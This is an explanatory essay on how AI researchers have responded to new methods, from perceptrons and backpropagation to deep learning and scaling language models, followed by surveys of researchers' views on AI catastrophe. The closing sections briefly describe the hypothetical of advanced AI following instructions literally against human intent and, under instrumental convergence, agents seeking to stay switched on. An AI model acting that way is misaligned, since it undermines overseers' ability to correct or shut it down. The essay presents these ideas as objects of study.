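| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the middle two lines shows that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ can't be negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last line.

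One extra "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose it switches on only when both inputs are on, and then adds −2 to the output unit's total. With input weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, either input alone turns the output on, but both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that researchers knew about this remedy by the early 1960s. But they lacked a good way for a network to learn the weights leading into its hidden units, because a training example includes the correct output but not what each hidden unit should have done.

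### A theorem and a conjecture

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied larger machines in which many fixed detectors each respond to part of an image and a single output unit takes a weighted sum of their outputs. They proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of black points is odd or even, which is exclusive-or with many inputs, only if at least one detector covers the whole image. They also proved that no such machine can determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector covers only a small patch.

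The second proof resembles the argument about exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert chose a long figure that is in two pieces, so the total should be below the threshold. A small change at either end would join the pieces, so each change on its own must push the total above the threshold. Because no detector covers both ends, making both changes adds both increases, and the total is higher still. But after both changes the figure is in two pieces again, so the machine wrongly classifies it as connected.

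They also had practical objections. Some tasks needed weights of such different sizes that no simple device could store them, and learning time could grow faster than exponentially with the size of the image. They wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and that the results were generally disappointing, because the machines usually did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse as the problems got harder.

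Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion about networks with several trainable layers. They saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over to them. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to more layers would be "sterile", but they considered it important to research whether this was right. They added that a powerful learning theorem for such networks might yet be discovered.

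Many readers treated Minsky and Papert's opinion as part of their proof. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that this interpretation owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Symbolic AI had the money and the authority, and its supporters had an interest in keeping it free of serious alternatives. Papert admitted in 1988 that the field had almost inevitably used *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". According to 37steps, a blog about pattern recognition, people presenting work on multilayer networks were asked for almost 25 years, "didn't you read Minsky and Papert?"

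### Why researchers had already left

The decline had begun before the book appeared. In the early 1960s Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and another at the Stanford Research Institute both had serious difficulty training multilayer networks. Widrow moved on to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone systems, which were quite successful, and the other group switched to robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. In 1962 Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers. He kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he never got the large grants he wanted.

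Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argued that early computers reused a small amount of expensive circuitry for every step, while a machine built as a large network would have needed much more of it.

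Leaving the field in the mid-1960s therefore looks like a sound decision. People who had tried to train deeper networks had failed, and their skills were useful elsewhere. But anyone who took a proof about one layer as a proof about all neural networks was making a mistake that they could have recognised at the time. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed it out in a review in 1970, complaining that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. (He also remarked that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.)

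Minsky and Papert's guess was wrong, but they had labelled it as a guess, and nobody then had a practical way to train such networks. O'Toole's verdict seems too harsh on them and would be fairer if applied to some of their readers. Minsky and Papert weren't disinterested, though, since they later said they were partly motivated by concern about funding and effort going into misleading uses of neural networks. Olazaran declines to judge which side was right because he thinks the winner's technical superiority can't explain a controversy's outcome. His history shows how the opinion came to be treated as fact, but it can't by itself establish whether the opinion was reasonable.

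### Backpropagation

In 1970 or 1971 Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, showed Minsky a method that could train the hidden layers. By Werbos's account, Minsky told him it was not promising. Minsky told Olazaran in an interview that he remembered the idea but hadn't considered it practical, because it learned slowly, the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it, and in his experience such methods usually got stuck. Werbos later applied his method to political forecasting. Minsky was probably right about the computers, but the episode also illustrates the problem in Zollman's model, where a method that nobody uses produces no results that could change anyone's mind.

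David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986 under the name backpropagation. They replaced the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output. It's then possible to calculate which way to move every weight to reduce the error. For a hidden unit j, the calculation is

δⱼ = f′(netⱼ) × Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ

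Here δₖ is the error signal at output unit k, wₖⱼ is the weight from the hidden unit to that output unit, and f′(netⱼ) is how sensitive the hidden unit is to its input. A hidden unit has a larger error signal if it has a strong connection to an output that was badly wrong. The program changes each weight in proportion to the error signal of the receiving unit and the output of the sending unit, then repeats the process with more examples.

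Gradient descent can settle on weights that are better than any nearby but not the best possible. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this hardly mattered in their experiments. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that methods of this kind deteriorate on larger problems. They were unimpressed by the examples, which included a small network that needed 45,200 presentations to learn whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on. Their caution was reasonable, because experiments with four inputs are weak evidence about problems with thousands, but later networks showed that they were wrong about larger problems.

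Many researchers were convinced anyway. According to a count cited by Olazaran, the neural network community grew from about 200 to 1,200 people in the late 1980s. One attraction was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text with 95% accuracy on its training words and 78% on new text. A commercial program based on handwritten rules did better, but it had taken years to develop, while NETtalk had taken a summer. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at Bell Laboratories, described a network that learned to read digits with very little preparation of the images. This enthusiasm came less than twenty years after *Perceptrons*, so neural networks seem to have won support without an older generation of researchers having to die first.

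### The turn to support vector machines

Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that neural networks had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. In 2000 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference noted that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, while papers on support vector machines were more likely. This correlation alone doesn't show unfairness, since the neural network papers may have been worse.

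A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A computer can reliably find that boundary because the search can't get stuck on a worse one. The method came with a mathematical theory of how well it should do on new examples, and it worked well on the modest datasets of the time. Critics said that neural networks offered no guarantee of finding the best weights, had little theory behind them, and needed more data and computing power than anyone had.

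Networks did lack a guarantee, and large ones still do. But this was a poor reason to expect bad results in practice, because networks were already performing well. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared many methods on a standard test of handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same small detectors across the whole image, were among the best. In the comparison by Simard and colleagues, the best support vector machine and a simple convolutional network both had an error rate of 0.6%, or 60 mistakes in 10,000 digits. The network's rate fell to 0.4% when the researchers added training images with more realistic distortions, but they didn't train the support vector machine on those images. These results didn't justify abandoning either method.

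The complaint that neural networks lacked a theory was also accurate. In 1995 Larry Jackel, one of the Bell Laboratories researchers, bet Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of support vector machines, that by 2000 people would understand why large neural networks work, and he lost. Vapnik also lost a bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still be using networks like those of 1995. Scientists can reasonably prefer a method they can analyse, but Vapnik's bet was about whether networks would be useful, and the lack of a theory was weak evidence that they wouldn't be.

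The best objection to large neural networks was that data and computing power were scarce. A large network trained on too few examples can memorise them and then fail on new ones. But this objection was bound to weaken as computers improved. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that hardware was already about thirty times faster than in similar experiments eight years earlier, and that many supposedly essential tricks for training networks might only have been ways of coping with slow machines. Lack of computing power was a good reason to reject large networks in 1995, but by 2008 anyone who relied on that argument needed to check whether it still held.

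### How the approach survived

After the first decline, a few researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States kept working on neural networks, often in neuroscience or psychology, where symbolic AI had less influence. After the second, the work depended heavily on a few groups, including those of Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Yann LeCun in New York and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme under Hinton that brought several of these researchers together. The funding was small, but it helped the groups keep meeting and training students. The leaders already had established careers, like the geologists who adopted plate tectonics early, and could risk working on something unfashionable.

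Deep neural networks, meaning those with many layers, had their first big practical success in speech recognition. The standard systems used a statistical model to match short slices of sound to parts of words. From about 2009, Hinton's students and collaborators replaced that model with a deep network. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that, on a standard test of telephone conversations, this change cut the share of words transcribed wrongly from 27.4% to 18.5%.

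By 2011 Cireşan, Meier and colleagues had also used deep networks to get the best published results on handwritten digits and two standard tests of object recognition. These tests used small images, so sceptics could still doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs, but dismissing it altogether was getting harder to defend.

### The ImageNet result

The ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, tested programs on ordinary photographs. In 2012 entrants could train their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each new photograph, and the contest counted an error if none was right. AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up had a rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet used some newer refinements,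 but its basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. The main differences from networks of that decade were the amount of data and the use of two graphics processors, which trained AlexNet in less than a week.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark of this kind: a defined task, a fixed dataset divided into training and test examples, a measure of success, and a public ranking. Together they removed most of the usual grounds for argument. The competitors had accepted the measure before anyone knew who would win. AlexNet's winning entry relied partly on networks first trained on a larger collection of ImageNet photographs, but the team still had an error rate of 16.4% using only the contest's own training images. With so many test photographs, chance could not explain a gap of about ten percentage points. Researchers could see that this network made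 far fewer mistakes without accepting a theory of why neural networks worked or believing that they resembled the brain.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without such benchmarks. In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, the contest was a high-power test, so even evaluators who disliked neural networks could no longer easily favour the alternatives.

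However, the contest did not score methods on how well they learned from few examples or how easy they were to analyse. Experts could therefore have been right to switch to deep learning for image recognition and still have given up too early on other methods for other purposes. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks focused on accuracy suit deep learning, which improves reliably with more data and computing power. They say this is partly why support vector machines and several other approaches faded so quickly after about 2014.

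### A popular method that faded and a famous researcher's that didn't spread

The rejection of neural networks is the example people remember, but experts in the same field have also been too enthusiastic about other methods. In the early 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply handwritten rules to a specialist's task, such as diagnosing infections or configuring computers. Japan launched a ten-year, $850 million computing project in 1981 that emphasised this kind of AI, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits expert systems with significant industrial impact, and some did save money.

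Expert systems were expensive to maintain, however, because people had to write the rules and keep revising them, and the programs failed badly outside their narrow subject. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, warned of this in 1984. He described how a well-known medical program would prescribe two weeks of antibiotics for cholera and nothing else, and the patient would die of dehydration before the treatment ended. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and most AI researchers moved on. Buying an expert system for a narrow, stable task was often sensible, but expecting the approach to lead to general intelligence when this sort of failure was already in print looks more like a misjudgment than bad luck.

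Capsule networks are a more recent case, in which the new idea came from the established side of the field. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton proposed grouping a network's units into "capsules" that each represent a part of an object and its position and angle. Capsules for parts predict where the whole object should be, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree. For example, it should detect a face only if the eyes and mouth are in the right places relative to each other.

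The idea attracted much attention, but most researchers never adopted capsules. The network had an error rate of only 0.25% on handwritten digits, but 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a test with small colour photographs, where the best ordinary networks were below 4%. The capsule network was also slow to run. In 2019 Inyoung Paik and colleagues found that several procedures for combining the capsules' predictions often did worse than giving every connection the same strength.

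On that evidence they were probably right. But Paul Barham and Michael Isard argued in 2019 that hardware and software designed for ordinary networks made capsules hard to run efficiently, which limited how far anyone could test them. Neural networks had also lacked suitable machines for decades. Hinton's record was a good reason for his colleagues to try capsules, and many did, but it couldn't make up for slower training and worse results on photographs.

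## How machine learning researchers responded to deep learning and scaling

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025, revised October 2026), Honglin Bao, Beichen Lu and Kai Li examined how researchers who had built their careers on other methods responded to deep learning after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The most prolific researchers changed their work least. Papers that stayed close to their authors' earlier work came to rank lower in citations, but the researchers who wrote them published more.

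### Measuring who changed direction

Bao and colleagues identified the 5,359 people who published at least one paper at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences until 2022.

Persistence measures how closely the papers someone published in a given year resembled that person's earlier ones. A program turned titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. It then compared the year's papers with random samples of the person's older papers and gave a score from 0 to 100. The average was about 41. Switching to deep learning would lower someone's score even if they kept studying the same problem.

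To measure impact, they ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year. Their main regression is roughly

impact = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × After + controls + researcher + year

"After" is 1 from 2013 on and 0 before. The controls are the researcher's recent results and co-authors. The "researcher" term removes permanent differences between people, such as ability, so the regression compares each person's more persistent years with their less persistent ones.

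Before 2013, persistence had no clear relationship with impact. Afterwards, each additional point of persistence was associated with a citation percentile 0.177 points lower. An increase of one standard deviation, about 15 points, was therefore associated with a drop of about 2.7 percentile points, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 47th. This association is modest, and persistence alone explained less than 1% of the variation in impact.

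The penalty was also slow to appear. It was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew unevenly to 0.276 percentile points per point of persistence in 2022, the only year that clearly differed from 2012. A researcher who kept to an older method in 2014 gave up nothing measurable in citations, so it's hard to call that choice a misjudgment on this evidence.

### Who changed least

Researchers' persistence scores were about 3 points higher for each additional paper they had published in the previous year. Persistence was much less strongly associated with having highly cited papers, with scores differing by only 1.5 points between the bottom and the top of the citation ranking. Researchers who worked with long-standing co-authors also changed less.

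However, this analysis combines the years before and after 2013. Prolific researchers may always have changed direction slowly, so the result doesn't show that deep learning made them resist change. Part of the link may also be an artefact. If the program pools each set of papers before comparing them, two sets of ten will tend to look more alike than two single papers, because differences between individual papers average out.

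Researchers' age, again counted from their first publication, was almost unrelated to their impact and only weakly correlated with persistence. Output rose with age. The people who stopped publishing at the two conferences had mostly published little and were slightly more junior than those who stayed. These findings don't fit the explanation that an older generation kept to its methods until it left.

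Researchers can also score as highly persistent without resisting deep learning, for example if they were already working on neural networks in 2008 and carried on. Bao and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared researchers whose earlier work was slightly closer to deep learning than the median with those whose work was slightly further away. The closer group published more after 2013 and may have changed direction a little less.

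### How far the citation penalty can be trusted

Citations are a doubtful measure of merit when a whole field is moving to one subject. A good paper on support vector machines in 2018 had fewer potential readers than a mediocre one on deep networks. When Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic in the same year, the citation penalty for persistent researchers shrank by about a fifth. Topic popularity therefore explains some of the penalty, but persistent researchers were still cited less than others working on the same topic. This may be because they wrote weaker papers or because readers and reviewers preferred newer methods within each topic, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

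Comparing different people, instead of the same person in different years, gives a weaker result. The researchers matched 926 persistent scientists with 926 more adaptable ones with similar records before 2013. The persistent scientists published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This method gives each person one label for the whole decade, so it could miss a real effect. Still, the evidence that persistent scientists lost influence as a group is fairly thin.

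Many researchers also dropped out of the data. The number of researchers in the sample who published fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some of this drop is expected, because the sample by definition includes everyone who published in 2012. When Bao and colleagues assumed that the missing researchers had kept their previous level of impact, the penalty grew slightly. The penalty disappeared only under the extreme assumption that the missing researchers had no impact.

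### Why carrying on could be rational

The table shows the distribution of persistence among researchers after 2012. A "researcher-year" is one person's papers in one year. The last column gives the share of researcher-years with an average citation rank in the top tenth.

| Persistence | Share of researcher-years | Share of papers | Reached the top tenth for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 13% | 7% | 15% |
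| 25–50 | 60% | 42% | 11% |
| 50–75 | 24% | 36% | 6% |
| 75–100 | 4% | 16% | 0.3% |

The last column exaggerates the contrast, because someone with eight papers in a year will rarely have an extremely high average. But the regressions also show a trade-off between quantity and citations. A persistence score in the 60s was associated with about 0.95 more papers a year and an average rank 4.3 percentile points lower than a score in the 30s.

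Suppose a university scores researchers by multiplying the number of papers they publish each year by the papers' percentile. A researcher who adapts and publishes 1.5 papers at the 50th percentile would score 75. By persisting, the same researcher might publish 2.45 papers at about the 46th percentile and score roughly 112. A researcher whose employer rewards total output would do better to persist, while one who hopes to write a very influential paper would do better to adapt.

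Changing methods also takes time, and grant reviewers may prefer applicants to extend their existing work. Not everyone could have expected to gain as much as the researchers who moved furthest, since those may have been the people whose skills transferred best. Even researchers who believe that deep learning is the better method therefore have reasons to keep using their current methods.

### A new conference alongside the old ones

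Before the established conferences had accepted deep learning, two of its supporters, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, created the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which first met in Arizona in May 2013. They wrote in their announcement, *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*, that researchers interested in how machines learn useful representations of data had no common venue. They invited work on several approaches, including kernel learning, the family of methods that support vector machines belong to. According to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016), people still came to call it informally "the deep learning conference".

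ICLR also changed how reviewing worked. Under its *Call for Papers*, the conference website would keep reviews, comments and links to papers online even when the committee rejected a paper, and the authors could still submit it elsewhere.

A small group of researchers who already published at the main machine learning conferences built the new conference as a second venue for themselves. Just 65 of the 5,359 researchers followed by Bao and colleagues submitted to the first ICLR, but they accounted for about two-thirds of the submissions and 77% of the accepted papers.

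Over the next decade, the older conferences came to resemble ICLR. Bao and colleagues extracted keywords from the abstracts and found that the subjects most distinctive of ICLR became more common at NeurIPS and ICML, and that the overall gap in topics narrowed. Some of the narrowing may come from ICLR's growth, since keyword frequencies at a small conference are noisy. But in a separate comparison of the papers' meanings, the older conferences also moved closer to ICLR, while machine learning papers published elsewhere moved further away.

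The share of first-time authors at NeurIPS and ICML didn't jump after 2013, so a sudden influx of outsiders can't explain the change. Most of the field's prominent researchers were still publishing when it happened, whereas change in the biomedical subfields took the deaths of leading researchers. Reviewers may have come to favour deep learning, or authors may have sent the same kinds of papers to all three conferences.

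### Doubts about larger language models

A second dispute followed within deep learning, over scaling language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in large amounts of text. Scaling means making the network bigger and training it on more text with more computing power. Many specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, doubted that scaling would lead very far.

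In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's large language models. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former natural language processing researchers about how their field responded. R. Thomas McCoy remembers his research team deciding that transformers were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas, thought the design was conceptually wrong for language, and still does. But he says he didn't realise that such a model could do amazing things with enough training data.

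Google's BERT, a transformer released in 2018, broke records on many language tasks. According to Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, most people assumed that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as the company's previous model. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions to show his group that it was a "party trick", but after repeated attempts he had to admit that it was much more than that. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the topics of recent doctoral students' dissertations and concluded that a professor using it could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years.

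These were established academics, and direct experience with the system quickly persuaded them. But not all young researchers were enthusiastic. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student attending his first conference in 2022, thought the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence were "completely crazy". The interviews are few and rely on memory, so we need a survey to know how common each view was.

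### What NLP researchers believed in 2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified.

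| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should use more insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

Some of the gap between belief and prediction is to be expected, because people who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50%, which pulls the average prediction towards the middle. But guessing near 50% can't explain the whole gap. Half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and the average prediction was at least 12 points below that. Respondents had again overestimated how far their colleagues had given up on linguistics.

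In 2022 the sceptics were a large majority but seem to have thought the field was evenly split. Michael and colleagues point out that such mistakes can affect what people work on, for instance when a young researcher avoids a topic because they wrongly think others don't value it. A researcher who wanted to study linguistic structure may have felt more isolated than they were. Supporters of scaling had fewer allies among these researchers than they probably thought.

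The survey may have missed many of the people scaling up models. About 73% of respondents worked in academia, 58% were in the United States, and the largest group had heard about the survey through Twitter. Bowman, who co-wrote the survey, told Quanta Magazine that industry researchers did much of the early work on scaling, and that they had little contact with academic NLP researchers, who saw them as outsiders.

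Respondents' interests may also have influenced their answers. People who thought the field focused too much on scale were also more likely to think that private companies had too much influence over it (a correlation of 0.43). Few universities could afford to train the largest models, so academics had reason to wish that scaling mattered less, though someone could hold both opinions for good reasons. Seniority doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the ten strongest links between respondents' characteristics and their answers involved sector, gender, country and minority status.

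### The reaction to ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Iz Beltagy, then at the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading natural language processing (NLP) conference the following week, somebody asked whether it would be the last one. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues wrote in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2024) that many NLP researchers were going through "an existential crisis".

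Most of the field reorganised around large language models within about a year, though persuasion was only part of the reason. Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, recalls hearing from a manager that the company had dismissed some researchers and that the rest would have to build or adapt such models. Younger researchers, such as doctoral students halfway through a dissertation, had more to lose than their seniors because they didn't have tenure, and some formed support groups.

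Some people also began to resist evidence of language models' weaknesses, much as others had once dismissed evidence of their strengths. In late 2023, Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, published a paper showing that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether the experiments were correct, which had never happened to Choi before. Choi says it was "almost as if I'd hurt their baby".

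### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

The assumption that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT had proved wrong by 2020, and so has the broader expectation that language models would soon stop improving. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code that was kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) cites the data in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as support for the claim in the title. The data come from one company and cover one kind of text, but they are hard to reconcile with a plateau.

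In 2022, 83% of respondents rejected the statement that scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be sufficient for practically any important problem in NLP, given the data and computing power that could exist this century. A person could reject this and still expect rapid progress. Much of the progress since then has come from more than size. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Reinforcement learning is decades old, so people could argue about whether o3 counts as a scaled-up existing technique.

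Later surveys asked about a more ambitious goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had 24 experienced researchers assess the state of the field and surveyed the wider community, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). In that survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey had 475 participants, but the 76% may describe a smaller, self-selected group because participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, for example (AAAI, 2025). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential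 Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 27% of participants agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI.

Such doubts have persisted through several years of progress. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, notes that a report from Stanford's long-running AI100 study still described scaling as hitting limits in November 2026. That was less than two weeks before people began analysing OpenAI's data.

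In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made another sceptical argument, that a model trained only on text would never understand what the text means, however fluent it became. They compared it to a highly intelligent octopus that learns to imitate human messages by observing their patterns. They argued that the octopus would never understand what the messages say about life on land. Better predictions or higher test scores can't refute this argument, because Bender and Koller already accept that the imitation may be excellent. For the same reason, the argument gave researchers little help in forecasting what larger models would be able to do.

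## Established AI researchers' judgments of AI risk

A researcher who dismisses work on AI risk may think that AI is unlikely to do serious harm, or that a particular way of studying the danger won't help, or won't help yet. Someone can hold either view without the other. A computer scientist might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still think that today's alignment papers will be useless for the systems that matter.

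In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI system would carry out its instructions literally, even when people had not intended the result. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

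Resistance mostly involves the second judgment, but it could also distort the first, because someone who doesn't want to change direction has a motive to believe that no change is needed.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 each to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) did. They all estimated the chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

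Each respondent also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those asked whether future AI advances would cause this, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. Of those asked whether human inability to control AI would cause it, 51% did. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, because people answer in round numbers and the share giving 10% or more had passed one half. We shouldn't read much into the exact medians.

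People are also bad at expressing small chances as percentages. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but some of those who wrote 5% may only have meant "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

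Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics also declined, the results would make the field look more worried than it is. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is good evidence that the figure didn't come from people who were already worried about AI, but it doesn't answer the objection that the questions themselves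 suggested a danger.

### What worries them most

A newer, larger survey seems to contradict these results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysed responses came from about 4% of the people invited.

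They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. About 3% of the answers were about existential risk, another 4% were about alignment and control, and a few more were about advanced AI, safety or human disempowerment. Together, these categories account for at most 12% of the answers. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) each came up more often than existential risk.

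The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is certain to flood elections with fake videos could easily name the videos as their top worry. False information also came first when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. We can't infer from people's top worry what else they consider possible, so O'Donovan and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable.

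The 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers described earlier used a third wording, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Depending on the question, one could therefore report that 3%, 36% or about half of AI researchers take catastrophic risk seriously.

### Seniority and time in the field

If established researchers dismissed AI risk because of their position, more senior researchers should be less concerned. Grace and colleagues published a breakdown, by citation count, of the respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The groups overlap, since anyone with 10,000 citations also has 1,000.

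| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| 100 or more citations | 62% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 59% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48% |

The most cited researchers are about as worried as everyone else, though people with over 1,000 citations took part in the survey at only 69% of the average rate. Time in the field matters somewhat more, with researchers of twenty years' experience ten points less worried than respondents overall. The breakdown doesn't include the size of each group, so some of that gap may be chance. Still, nearly half of the longest-serving researchers put the chance of an outcome like human extinction at 5% or more, so any resistance to the idea among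 them is not very strong.

In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Researchers may have changed their minds, or newcomers with different views may have replaced earlier respondents. We can't tell which from these surveys, because each one sampled people who had recently published rather than following the same group. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so many weren't in the field in 2016.

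### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines whether the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers know. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses, or about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

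Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. Nearly half (47%) said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and only 21% for instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The survey's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence. The 63% who were unfamiliar with it include people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

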